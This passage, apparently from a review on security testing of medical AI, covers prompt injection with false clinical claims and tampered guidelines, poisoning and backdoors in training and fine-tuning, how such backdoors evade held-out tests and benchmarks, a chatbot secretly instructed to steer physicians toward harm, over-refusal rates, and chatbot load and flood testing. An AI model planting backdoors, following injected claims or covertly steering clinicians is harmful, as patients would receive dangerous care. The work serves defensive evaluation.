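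Most of the changed answers moved to the option that the false statement supported, so random variation can't explain them. However, reviewers confirmed that the original answer was still correct for only 84.3% of the altered questions they examined. In some of the rest, the model may have been right to change its answer. Clinicians judged that 34 of 89 answers to altered questions (38.2%) were wrong, incorporated the false claim and could cause serious harm. This rate shouldn't be applied to all attacked answers, because 84% of the answers in that sample were wrong, which seems to be a higher share than in the full test.

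In another version of the test, the models were given a true statement supporting the correct answer as well as false ones supporting the others. Average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as with no added text. But the models switched away from 18.7% of the answers they had originally got right, which the average doesn't show because they improved on other questions.

False claims changed 18.5% of correct answers when presented as a patient's own belief and 69.5% when presented as a guideline or clinical document. Live Science's *Rectal garlic insertion for immune support* describes a similar result from a study of 20 models, which accepted false claims 9% of the time when they were phrased in casual language and 46% when they were phrased in clinical language. A tester who only plays a misinformed patient is therefore likely to underestimate the danger from a tampered document.

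In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 500 hospital cases, each with a genuine guideline excerpt and a tampered copy, and asked which was more trustworthy. The models chose the tampered copy 40.6% of the time, largely because they tended to choose whichever excerpt came first. They chose it 63.3% of the time when it came first and 17.7% when it came second, so a test that used only one order could have produced either figure.

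Omar and colleagues also report that models failed most often when the tampering removed a safety warning, which is plausible because an omission is hard to notice. However, the counts for the different kinds of tampering add up to 12,002, although the models made only 10,500 decisions, so the breakdown is less reliable than the overall failure rate.

### What white-box access adds

The attackers in all these tests had no access to the model's parameters. A tester with that access can see how likely the model is to produce each possible next word, and so can tell when a change has brought it closer to a harmful answer even though it still refuses. The tester can also calculate gradients. Words can't be adjusted in small steps as pixel values can, so the tester uses the gradients to shortlist promising replacement words and then tests them.

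White-box access also lets a tester tailor separate attacks to the model and its filters. Another option is to retrain the model on harmful advice, but that is a form of poisoning. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* studies both this method and prompt attacks.

### Defences and their measured effect

The table shows how several defences changed the results. The attacks and measures differ from row to row, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences.

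| Defence | Source | Model or system | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to behave ethically | Clusmann and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.8% | 27.8% |
| Web search to check claims | Zhou and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5% | 16.1% |
| Filter that rewrites the user's message | Lee, Jang and Choi | Qwen-2.5-72B | 65.7% | 50.7% |
| Program that removes injected text | Sakib and colleagues | Team of Llama models | 60.9% | 23.9% |
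| Check against the patient's findings | Sakib and colleagues | Team of Llama models | 60.9% | 7.4% |

Most of these defences work well only for some models. The ethical instruction did not help the other three models that Clusmann and colleagues tested, and neither did having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer. A smaller Gemini model still had a 40.7% failure rate with web search. Zhou and colleagues also warned models that the added medical information might be false, but this reduced the attack success rate by only 10 to 14 percentage points.

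Defences can also make a chatbot less safe or less useful. When Lee, Jang and Choi strengthened the operator's instructions to one small medical model, its rate of severe harm under direct attack rose from 88.1% to 100%. Another model, Meditron-70B, refused 16.0% of harmless questions without any defence and 33.6% with a combination of filters. Test reports should include the refusal rate for harmless questions, because a chatbot that refuses everything would resist every attack.

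Sakib and colleagues studied systems in which several models discuss a case before deciding. Discussion did not reliably protect against the attack, because every model in the team read the same injected text. With Llama models, the attack succeeded 60.9% of the time against a team and 52.2% against a single model.

Their own defence separates a patient's findings, such as symptoms and test results, from clinical judgments, such as diagnoses and recommendations. If a judgment in the record supports the system's decision, another model checks every judgment against the findings alone. The defence removes any that fail, and the system decides again. In one example, the record included a false note that experts recommended only reassurance for a newborn exposed to HIV. The findings didn't support this, so the defence deleted the note, and the system went back to recommending preventive medication.

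This reduced attack success on exam questions to between 4% and 7%, and accuracy without an attack changed by less than one percentage point. But when the attacker could read the system's answer and rewrite the text up to five times, the attack succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases, compared with 54% to 84% without the defence. Sakib and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with access to the defence's models might succeed more often. The defence also treats the findings as correct, so it would not catch a falsified laboratory result. And it sometimes deletes true notes. On the hardest questions, a true note raised accuracy from 37% to 83% without the defence, but only to 52% with it.

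Having human experts check critical decisions, as Clusmann and colleagues suggest, may be a weak safeguard, according to *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 225 physicians made decisions on cases in their own field, neurocritical care, with help from a chatbot. When the chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards harmful options, they made harmful decisions 49% of the time, compared with 2% when it was told to steer them towards correct ones. The harmful chatbot gave misleading help throughout the conversation, so a single injected passage might do less damage. But of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with that chatbot, 141 reported nothing unusual about it.

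## Tests with poisoned training data

The attacks in the previous sections leave the model unchanged. In a poisoning test, the tester corrupts some of the training data, trains a new model on it and measures the damage. This shows how easily someone could sabotage the training process, but not whether someone has already sabotaged the model on sale, because the retrained copy is a different model. A hospital needs to know both, and existing sabotage is harder to find.

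### Running the test

The tester needs the developer's training program and data, or a close copy of them, so usually only the developer can run this test. It has five steps:

1. Set aside clean test cases from a source that the imagined attacker can't reach. Otherwise the answers used for marking could be poisoned too.
2. Train one model on clean data for comparison.
3. Decide what the attacker can change. In label flipping, they change the recorded diagnosis and leave the scan alone. In a clean-label attack, they can alter the scan but not its diagnosis, which is realistic when specialists label the data later. Vassilev and colleagues note that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples.
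4. Corrupt a chosen number of records and retrain. Repeat this with different random selections, then with larger and smaller numbers.
5. Score every model on clean cases and on the cases that the attack was meant to affect.

A backdoor test also needs two controls. The tester runs the clean model on inputs that contain the trigger, to check whether the trigger causes errors even without poisoning. They also run the poisoned model on inputs that contain a similar trigger, to see how specific the backdoor is.

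Unlike a heart-rhythm classifier, a large language model takes too much compute to retrain several times. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch for their main experiment. For some other experiments, they reduced the compute needed by starting from a public model saved halfway through its training and continuing with poisoned data.

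### What a held-out score can reveal

A held-out test usually exposes indiscriminate poisoning, an availability attack, because the attack lowers accuracy for all patients. The test can miss targeted poisoning and backdoors, which are integrity attacks.

If an attacker targets a group of patients that makes up 2% of the test cases, overall accuracy falls by at most two percentage points, even if the poisoned model is wrong about every patient in that group. Testers could find the problem by scoring each group separately, but only if they pick the right group and have enough patients in it.

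For a model with a backdoor, the held-out score is

*A* = (1 − *q*) · *C* + *q* · *R*,

where *q* is the share of test cases that contain the trigger, *C* is accuracy on ordinary cases and *R* is accuracy on cases with the trigger. In the ECG experiment by Chang and colleagues described earlier, *C* was 83.05% and the backdoor worked 97.67% of the time, so *R* was about 2%. Even if one test recording in 1,000 happened to contain the trigger, the score would be 82.97%.

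The clean network scored two points higher, but this difference wouldn't expose the backdoor either. A hospital that buys the poisoned network has no clean version to compare it with. On a test set of 1,000 recordings, chance alone could also raise or lower the score by about two points.

### Backdoors in heart-rhythm and mortality models

The ECG backdoor's success depended heavily on how much data the attacker poisoned. When Chang and colleagues kept the trigger at 2% of the recording's length but poisoned 1% of the training data instead of 5%, the backdoor never worked. It worked almost every time when they poisoned 10% and used a longer trigger. The whole dataset has 8,528 recordings, so 1% of the training data is at most 85 recordings and 5% is at most 426. A developer who tested only the 1% level would have wrongly concluded that the network resisted this backdoor.

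They also tested the attack on federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model by exchanging updates to its parameters instead of patient records. In a simulation with 100 participants, the shared model was 70.2% accurate without poisoning. When 30 participants each poisoned 40% of their own recordings, the backdoor worked 65.4% of the time and ordinary accuracy fell to 66.4%.

Chang and colleagues conclude that the backdoor gets stronger as more participants are compromised and as each one poisons more data. Their results support the claim about the amount of data better than the claim about the number of participants. When each compromised participant poisoned 10% of their data, the backdoor's success rate was 22.8% with 20 compromised participants and 17.0% with 50. Ordinary accuracy fell by almost ten points in one version, which a held-out test might reveal, but two of the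 poisoned models scored slightly higher than the clean one. Differences of a few points may therefore be noise.

In the intensive-care mortality model, poisoning 1% of the records gave a backdoor success rate of 94.05% for logistic regression. This result is harder to interpret because Chang and colleagues describe no control in which a clean model was tested on the same altered records. Most intensive-care patients survive, so if the trigger was meant to produce a prediction of survival, a model that predicted survival for nearly everyone would score highly without any backdoor.

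### Flipped labels in CT scans and mortality prediction

To test indiscriminate poisoning, Chang and colleagues corrupted the training data of a model that outlines organs in abdominal CT scans. They measured its performance with the Dice score,

Dice = 2 |*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|),

where *A* is the area the model marks and *B* is the correct area. A score of 1 means that the two match perfectly, and 0 means that they don't overlap. In each poisoned scan, the researchers relabelled a random half of the marked area. Poisoning 10% of the scans reduced the Dice score from 0.91 to 0.88.

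The loss is small on average, but it could mean slightly rougher outlines on every scan or a badly misplaced organ on a few. The difference would matter to a surgeon, so a test report should give results for the worst scans as well as the average.

For mortality prediction, they flipped the recorded outcomes of randomly chosen patients. The table shows the accuracy of six kinds of model.

| Model | No labels flipped | 10% flipped | 30% flipped | 50% flipped |
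|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.2% | 11.5% |
| Logistic regression | 88.5% | 88.4% | 83.7% | 19.1% |
| Decision tree | 86.5% | 77.6% | 62.8% | 48.2% |
| Neural network | 89.8% | 87.5% | 80.9% | 42.3% |
| Random forest | 91.2% | 90.6% | 81.2% | 42.0% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 90.4% | 90.2% | 86.3% | 20.3% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that with 10% of the labels flipped, only the decision tree lost much accuracy. But the first row gives reason to doubt accuracy as a measure. The support vector machine's scores with no labels flipped and with half of them flipped add up to exactly 100%. This would happen if 88.5% of the test patients survived and the model predicted survival for everyone before the attack and death for everyone after it.

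Chang and colleagues don't report how many patients survived, so this is an inference, but two other details support it. Logistic regression also had 88.5% accuracy on clean data, which is what it would score if it too predicted survival for everyone. The second detail is that flipping half the labels at random removes any link between the patients' data and the recorded outcomes. A model trained on such labels should be right about some patients by luck, and it is hard to explain how it could be wrong about 88.5% of them unless it gave everyone the same answer.

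If the inference is correct, the support vector machine was useless before the attack, and its steady score at 10% poisoning is not evidence of robustness. The neural network also looks worse than Chang and colleagues suggest. Its accuracy fell from 89.8% to 87.5%, below the accuracy of predicting that every patient survives.

Poisoning can seriously damage a useful model while barely changing its accuracy. Suppose that 115 of 1,000 patients die. A clean model correctly predicts 60 of the deaths and raises 40 false alarms, so its accuracy is 90.5%. A poisoned version correctly predicts only 20 deaths and raises 10 false alarms, so its accuracy is 89.5%. The poisoned model catches two-thirds fewer deaths, but its accuracy is only one percentage point lower. Testers should therefore report the share of deaths the model catches, the number of false alarms and the AUC.

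### False medical text and harmful fine-tuning

Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the web, where anyone can publish. Alber and colleagues tested the effect of false medical claims in this text. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary of their *Nature Medicine* paper by the US health agency AHRQ, reports that even a small amount of misinformation can produce harmful models.

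Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports a test in which researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (words or parts of words) with vaccine misinformation, using 2,000 fake articles. Harmful content rose by 4.8%. The researchers generated 150,000 such articles within 24 hours, so an attacker could easily produce enough.

It's unclear from this account whether the 4.8% increase is relative or in percentage points, which affects how many answers a tester needs. Suppose 10% of a clean model's answers were harmful. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 14.8%, a tester would need roughly 700 answers from each model. Detecting a rise to 10.48% would take more than 60,000 from each. NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, reports that popular benchmarks failed to identify the poisoned models. The team is developing a way to check a model's output against a knowledge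 graph, a structured collection of medical facts. This could catch false statements whatever their cause, if the graph covers the subject.

Attackers can also poison fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that adapts a model to a task. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on 1,000 summaries of hospital notes paired with answers that discouraged COVID-19 vaccination, added a dangerous drug combination or ordered unnecessary scans. They then tested the models on data from 200 other patients. The table compares models fine-tuned on good and bad answers.

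| Recommendation | GPT-4o, good answers | GPT-4o, bad answers | Llama-3.3 70B, good answers | Llama-3.3 70B, bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% | 100.0% | 12.9% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% | 46.8% | 98.0% |

Yang and colleagues report that the poisoned versions of GPT-4o performed about as well as the clean ones on three medical question sets, which overstates the similarity in places. The version trained to recommend the drug combination scored 61.2% on one set, compared with 67.7% for its clean counterpart, a larger gap than chance would normally produce. A clean model fine-tuned for a different task scored 61.6% on the same questions, so a buyer who saw only the 61.2% would have no reason to suspect poisoning.

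This attack would be easier to find than a backdoor because the bad advice appeared for ordinary patients, without a secret trigger. A tester could count how often the model recommended the vaccine. But when the researchers had GPT-4o reword the requests, the attack's success rate fell by an average of about 43 percentage points for the poisoned GPT-4o and 17 for Llama. The models had partly learned to give bad advice in response to a particular wording, so a hospital should test a model with the exact instructions its own software will send, as well as with other versions.

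### How many poisoned examples does an attacker need?

Most of these experiments describe poisoning as a share of the training data. If that share determines whether an attack succeeds, a larger dataset is safer, because the attacker has to contribute more poisoned data. Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by planting a backdoor in language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

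The attack worked on every size of model with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The attack failed with 100 documents. When the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference to the attack's success.

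These results come from simple backdoors and general-purpose models. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents. A backdoor that produces gibberish is also closer to an availability attack than to false medical advice. (Backdoors can instead make a model's answers very slow, as a later section explains.)

The attack by Yang and colleagues needed far more poisoned data. Its effect grew with the share of bad examples, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only when that share reached about 75%. The most likely reason is that this attack had no trigger phrase. Ordinary documents never contain the trigger phrase, so clean data can't teach the model a different response to it. Without a trigger, good and bad examples give opposite answers to the same request, so each good example counteracts the bad ones.

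In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) drew on 41 security studies to construct eight hypothetical attacks on health care. They conclude that an attack can succeed with 100 to 500 poisoned samples, regardless of the size of the dataset. In their opening example, an insider slips about 250 images into a collection of a million, and the resulting model misses early lung cancers in certain demographic groups.

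That example has no artificial trigger. If the targeted group supplied a tenth of the collection, the model would train on nearly 100,000 correct images of that group along with the 250 poisoned ones. According to Vassilev and colleagues, attacks on whole groups of patients or other subjects need a number of poisoned samples proportional to the size of the group, so 250 may be far too few. The estimate is more plausible for an insider who adds an artificial mark to the images, but that person would also have to get the mark onto future patients' scans. The ECG results don't show whether the number or the share of poisoned samples matters for clinical models, because attacks with up to 85 poisoned recordings failed and attacks with up to 426 succeeded on a dataset of a single size, so either could explain the difference.

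Abtahi and colleagues also estimate that poisoning would commonly go undetected for 6 to 12 months, and for years in some cases. These times are judgments about hypothetical attacks, not measurements, and Abtahi and colleagues rate their confidence as medium for five of the scenarios, low for three and high for none. The scenarios are more useful for identifying people to include in a threat model, such as radiology technicians, pathology staff and data analysts, who can all add training data as part of their normal jobs.

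### Defences during training

Developers can try to remove poisoned records before training. Vassilev and colleagues describe a method that adds records to the training set one at a time and rejects any that lower the model's accuracy. This suits indiscriminate poisoning, but it would probably miss backdoored records because they do little harm to accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Another method divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a vote. One poisoned record can then corrupt only one model. Changing one vote narrows the winning margin by at most two, so *m* poisoned records can't change the result if the margin is greater than 2*m*. For example, if 50 models vote 40 to 10 that a scan is healthy, the margin is 30, and up to 14 poisoned records can't change the answer. This protects against a small attack, but not against 250 records spread across all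 the parts. Each model also learns from only a fiftieth of the data, which may make it less accurate.

### What a hospital can check without the training data

A hospital that can't retrain the model can ask where the data came from, who labelled them and who has changed the model since. Digital signatures can confirm that a downloaded model is the one its developer released. Checking them is sensible because clinical researchers often build on public models. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes a demonstration in which someone posted a tampered version of the language model GPT-J on a public site.

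The hospital should ask about the model's parameters as well as its training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1% of a model's parameters was enough to insert false medical facts, while its performance on other biomedical tasks remained similar. An audit of the training data would not detect this change. A signature can show that nobody has altered a model file since its release, but not that the training data were free of poisoning.

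A hospital or outside auditor with white-box access can also search for a trigger. For each diagnosis, they use gradients to look for a small pattern that makes the model give that diagnosis for almost any image. If one diagnosis needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the model may have a backdoor for it. But finding such a pattern doesn't prove that anyone planted it, because the universal perturbations discussed earlier also fool clean models with a single pattern. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study by Khaddaj and colleagues showing that backdoors can't be distinguished from natural features of the data without some assumption about the attack.

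A search that finds no trigger doesn't prove that the model is safe either. Most of these searches were designed for image classifiers and assume that the trigger is a fixed pattern. They may miss a trigger that changes from image to image or is spread across a patient's blood pressure readings. In text, the trigger could be any of a huge number of phrases.

Inspecting the parameters has limits too. Yang and colleagues found that poisoned fine-tuning changed Llama's parameters more than clean fine-tuning did, but they point out that an unusually large change is hard to recognise without a clean model for comparison. Another method trains a program to recognise poisoned models, but according to Vassilev and colleagues, it needs thousands of example models.

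A hospital can run some checks using only queries, such as rewording its requests to see whether the advice changes. This works less well against an attacker who prepares for it. When Yang and colleagues included reworded requests in the poisoned training data, rewording reduced the attack's success by only about 10 points for GPT-4o and not at all for Llama. Abtahi and colleagues propose running models from several suppliers and investigating cases where the models disagree, especially if the disagreements cluster in one group of patients. They describe this use of the method as unvalidated, and it would fail if the models shared poisoned data.

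Fine-tuning the model on the hospital's own clean records might weaken a backdoor, but it won't reliably remove it. In one experiment by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean text slowly reduced a backdoor's success, at a rate that varied with how they had planted it. They didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the full safety training that commercial models receive, but they cite *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) as suggesting that gibberish backdoors can survive two common forms of later training.

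The real poisoning cases that Vassilev and colleagues list involve an early Microsoft chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and a malware detection service. None involves a clinical model. In all three, attackers exploited a system that kept learning from new data after its release. A clinical model that its supplier regularly retrains on hospital records is vulnerable in the same way, so a hospital should repeat its checks after every update, using test cases that never enter the training data.

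## Load tests and flooding tests of health chatbots

Even a chatbot that resists every attack on its answers can fail to respond when too many patients use it at once or when someone deliberately sends more requests than it can handle. Testers can simulate both situations with the same tools, such as Locust, k6 and JMeter, which send requests from many simulated users and time the replies.

*Scalable Back-End for an AI-Based Diabetes Prediction Application* (2025) names load, stress, volume and spike tests as standard methods. The table describes the tests that matter most for a chatbot. Its pass marks are examples, not published standards.

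| Test | Traffic | Example of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Load | The demand expected in a busy hour | 99% of replies start within 2 seconds, and fewer than 1 request in 1,000 fails |
| Stress | Demand that rises until the service fails | The service copes with twice the busiest expected hour |
| Spike | A sudden jump, for example after news of an outbreak | Waits return to normal within five minutes |
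| Endurance | Normal demand for days | Replies don't slow down, and errors don't increase |
| Simulated denial-of-service flood | Normal demand plus a huge number of requests from a hostile sender | Patients get the same service as in the load test |

Load, stress, spike and endurance tests measure whether the service can meet legitimate demand, while a flood test measures whether it can contain a hostile sender. Suppose patients send 2 requests a second, an attacker sends 50, and the service rejects 96% of the total. The service has worked well if all the rejected requests came from the attacker, but badly if many came from patients. Testers therefore need to label each simulated request as patient or attacker and report results for the two groups separately.

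The tests also need different settings. *A Dockerized Approach to Dynamic Endpoint Management for RESTful Application Programming Interfaces* describes a load test, outside health care, in which the testers bypassed a limit of 10 requests a second to see how the software behind it performed. Bypassing the limit makes sense in a stress test, but it has to stay on in a flood test because it is one of the main things to check.

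### How a chatbot handles a request

A new request waits in a queue until the server has room for it. The model then processes the whole input, including the earlier conversation, and generates its reply one token at a time. To avoid repeating work for every token, the server stores the model's intermediate calculations in a part of its memory called the key-value cache, and longer conversations take up more of this cache.

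*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that modern servers use continuous batching, which means they work on many replies at once and start another from the queue as soon as one finishes. A patient with a short question therefore doesn't have to wait for every long answer to end. If the cache fills up, the server either holds back new requests or interrupts replies already in progress.

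The number of patients a server can handle depends on how long their conversations are. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for staff at a Japanese university hospital. The system accepts up to 16 requests at a time, and its cache holds 695,195 tokens, enough for 16 conversations of about 43,000 tokens each but only two of the maximum length.

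### What testers measure

Five measures cover most of what a patient would notice:

- **Time to first token** is the delay before the reply starts to appear.
- **Time per token** is the average gap between one token and the next.
- **Throughput** is the number of requests completed, or tokens generated, per second across all users.
- **Error rate** is the share of requests that fail or time out.
- **95th and 99th percentile latency** are the delays that 95% and 99% of requests stay within.

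For a reply of *n* tokens,

total time = time to first token + (*n* − 1) × time per token.

If the first token takes 0.5 seconds and each later one takes 0.03 seconds, a reply of 300 tokens takes about 9.5 seconds. If the chatbot displays words as it generates them, the patient can start reading after half a second.

Averages and medians can hide the worst delays. *Bridging engineering and neuro-oncology* reports a stress test of a brain-tumour classifier. When the testers raised the number of simultaneous requests from 50 to 100, the median delay fell from 3.6 to 2.7 seconds, but the 95th percentile rose from 4.4 to 21.2 seconds and 8% of requests failed.

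Rare delays matter more in a conversation than in a single request. If slow replies occurred independently, a patient who received ten replies would have about a 10% chance of at least one delay beyond the 99th percentile and about a 40% chance of at least one beyond the 95th.

Measuring the 99th percentile of response time takes many requests. Enda and colleagues report that 99% of replies started within 0.12 seconds with 4 simultaneous requests and within 0.35 seconds with 16. The first figure comes from only 32 requests and the second from 128, so both depend almost entirely on the slowest one or two replies.

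### Little's law and a service with 32 slots

Little's law gives the average number of requests in progress:

*L* = *λW*,

where *λ* is the number of requests that arrive each second and *W* is the average time each one spends in the service.

Suppose a chatbot can generate 32 replies at once, each reply takes an average of 10 seconds, and patients send 2 requests a second. On average, the chatbot is generating 2 × 10 = 20 replies at once. The service saturates at 32 ÷ 10 = 3.2 requests a second, when it is always generating 32 replies. Above that rate, the queue of waiting requests keeps growing.

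Waits grow steeply even before saturation because patients send requests at uneven intervals and some replies take longer than others. When several requests arrive together, a queue forms, and a nearly full service has little spare capacity to clear it. The table shows the waits predicted by a standard queueing model in which patients send requests independently and reply times vary randomly around 10 seconds.

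| Requests per second | Average slots in use | Requests that have to wait | Average wait across all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 20 | 1% | 0.01 seconds |
| 2.8 | 28 | 36% | 0.9 seconds |
| 3.0 | 30 | 63% | 3.2 seconds |
| 3.1 | 31 | 80% | 8.0 seconds |
| 3.2 | 32 | All | Grows without limit |

Raising demand from 2.0 to 2.8 requests per second adds less than a second to the average wait, but raising it further to 3.1 adds about seven seconds. A chatbot with short waits at current demand could therefore be much closer to failure than hospital staff think.

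Real chatbots can saturate sooner than this, because each reply slows down as the server handles more of them at once. In the tests by Enda and colleagues, total output rose from 544 tokens a second with 4 simultaneous requests to 908 with 16, so each request's share fell from 136 to 57. If replies in the example took 14 seconds when all 32 slots were in use, the service would saturate at about 2.3 requests a second instead of 3.2.

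Testers can also use Little's law to check their results. In the brain-tumour test with 50 requests in progress, the service completed 13.1 requests a second, which implies an average delay of 50 ÷ 13.1 = 3.8 seconds. The measured average was 3.7 seconds. A large mismatch would suggest a mistake in the measurements.

### Designing the test

The tester should work on a staging copy, a separate installation with the same software and settings, so that the test can't cut off real patients. The copy also needs the same computing power as the real service, or a known fraction of it, for the results to apply to that service.

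Testers can use simulated patients instead of real patients' records. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* is a useful example, although it tested the safety of chatbots' answers rather than their capacity. Clinicians wrote ten patient profiles covering four levels of suicide risk. Some of the patients described their feelings openly, while others were vague. A language model played each patient in conversations of up to 20 turns or 4,000 words.

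Realistic conversation length is important in a load test because short opening questions alone will make the service look too fast. *Exploring the possibilities and limitations of customized large language model* reports that a cervical-screening chatbot replied more slowly with each turn, probably because the system reprocessed the whole conversation every time. With a single user, the system that Enda and colleagues tested took 0.26 seconds to start replying to an input of 1,130 tokens and 41.6 seconds for one of 245,891 tokens. Their tests with several simultaneous requests used inputs of no more than 1,024 tokens.

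A load test can hide an overload if each simulated user waits for a reply before sending another request, because the users then send requests more slowly whenever the service slows down. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test three small general-purpose models on one graphics processor. The median time to first token was 0.09 seconds with 200 simulated users, 12 seconds with 500 and 18.5 seconds with 1,000.

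In the 32-slot example, 50 users of this kind would never send more than 3.2 requests a second between them. Each request would take about 16 seconds, however long the test ran. Real patients keep arriving even when the service is slow. If they sent 3.5 requests a second, the queue would grow by 0.3 a second, and after an hour about 1,080 people would be waiting for over five minutes each. An attacker wouldn't slow down either. Testers should therefore fix the rate at which requests arrive instead of the number of users. k6 can do this, according to *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026).

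The tester then raises the arrival rate in steps until the service fails, holding each step long enough for a queue to form. Smaller steps give a more precise answer. Olympio and colleagues tested nothing between 200 and 500 users, so they know only that the sharp slowdown begins somewhere in that range. Tests also need repeating under controlled conditions. In their study, the average variation between repeated runs was 15.2% with the loosest procedure and 2.2% with the strictest, in which they ran tests one at a time, restarted the server for each input length and excluded a 30-second warm-up. With the loosest procedure, a developer could easily mistake a 10% slowdown for chance.

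Recovery time needs to be measured separately because delays can continue after a flood ends. Suppose a service can handle 3.2 requests a second and patients send 2. If an attacker adds 5 a second, the queue grows by 3.8 a second and reaches about 228 requests after one minute. When the attacker stops, the service has only 1.2 requests a second of spare capacity, so clearing the queue takes over three minutes. After a five-minute flood, it would take about 16 minutes. The developer can shorten this by deleting queued requests whose sender has disconnected or exceeded a limit.

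If another company hosts the model, the tester needs its permission before sending unusual amounts of traffic. A flood could slow the service for the company's other customers, break its terms of use or run up a large bill. The tester can instead replace the model with a simple program that returns prepared text at a realistic speed. This tests the chatbot's own software but not the hosting company's capacity or limits.

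Some delays come from the provider even when few people are using the chatbot. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) tested chats that used hosted models, with up to 20 sessions at once. Delays depended mainly on the model and the provider, not on the number of sessions. No request failed, but in the worst combination, 5% of replies took more than 20 seconds to start appearing. Some patients could therefore wait for replies even when the hospital's own servers have plenty of capacity.

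### Containing a flood

Developers usually limit how many requests each account can send. In the example, a limit of six a minute would cut an attacker with one account from 5 requests a second to 0.1, leaving the service with ample capacity for patients. An attacker with 50 accounts could still send 5 a second without exceeding the limit. A flood test should therefore include one fast sender and many slower ones.

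The tester should also check whether the defence blocks patients. People in the same hospital or student residence may share an internet address, so a per-address limit could block them all. A frightened patient who sends many short messages could exceed a per-account limit.

A flood of ordinary questions is only one way to make a health chatbot unavailable. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, analysed a hypothetical assistant that answers patients and clinicians, reads health records and uses outside tools such as translators. They identified seven routes by which an attacker could disrupt access:

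- flooding the model with prompts;
- trapping the software that coordinates the assistant's tools in endless loops;
- filling its memory or its queue of tasks;
- attacking an outside service on which the assistant depends;
- injecting a prompt that sets off excessive work;
- tampering with the model so that certain inputs cause delays or errors;
- getting around access controls in order to exceed usage limits.

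The routes share five weaknesses: no limit on queries, sessions that stay open after use, weak login checks, no checks on inputs, and connections to other software that accept unlimited requests. A tester can look for each weakness separately and can switch off each outside service in turn to see whether the chatbot still works.

Nagaraja and Bahsi gave prompt flooding a severity of 6.5 out of 10 and the other six routes 7.5. This is weak evidence that flooding is less dangerous, because they based the scores on similar flaws in other software, not on attacks against a working assistant. They also had to derive part of the flooding score themselves because the flaw they chose had no official rating. Their method assumes that an attacker uses the easiest available weakness, so adding a limit on queries would not lower any of the seven scores while the attacker could still exploit weak logins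 or unlimited connections. In practice, a limit would hinder a simple flood, but the other four weaknesses are still worth checking for.

### What a patient sees when the model is down

Technical pass criteria don't measure whether a failure is dangerous. A patient who asks about opening hours can try again later, but one who reports chest pain or suicidal thoughts may need help immediately. A service can also be too slow even when it returns no errors. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) describes a public-service application that could not reliably serve 500 simultaneous users until its developers divided the requests among several copies of the model. With the larger of the two models they tested, 95% of replies then took up to 89 seconds, which might be acceptable for a question about a form but not for a possible heart attack.

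Testers should send urgent messages from simulated patients throughout the stress and flood tests, then check what appears on the screen. A reasonable standard is that anyone who gets no reply within a few seconds sees the local emergency number, a crisis line and a way to reach a person. The chatbot should display this message without using the model, because the model may have failed. It should also show the message to users who have reached a request limit and to those whose reply stops partway, because incomplete medical advice can be misleading.

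Testers could also simulate failures seen in recent ChatGPT outages. In November 2026, one outage affected logins and sign-ups for about ten hours, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT Down?*. Users who couldn't log in would not have seen an emergency message inside the chat, so a health chatbot's login page needs one too. IBTimes Australia's *Is ChatGPT Down?* reports that users saw an "Unable to load conversation" message later that month. In a health chatbot, this failure could hide safety advice the patient had received earlier.

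A fallback needs enough capacity too. If an outage sends 60 people an hour to a nurse line and each call takes 15 minutes, Little's law implies that an average of 15 nurses will be on the phone at once, so the line would need more than 15 to keep waits short. The tester should call the number during the test to check that the line is staffed and the queue isn't full.

Some systems stop on purpose when a safety check is unavailable. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks the actions a language model proposes for coordinating patients' care. The software allows no changes if it can't verify the current policy or write to its log. This prevents unchecked actions, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals need a plan for when the software is down.

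### Published tests and recent outages

Searches of preprints and medical journals found no published load test of a chatbot for patients, although companies may have run such tests privately. The closest published tests involve hospital staff or measure one request at a time.

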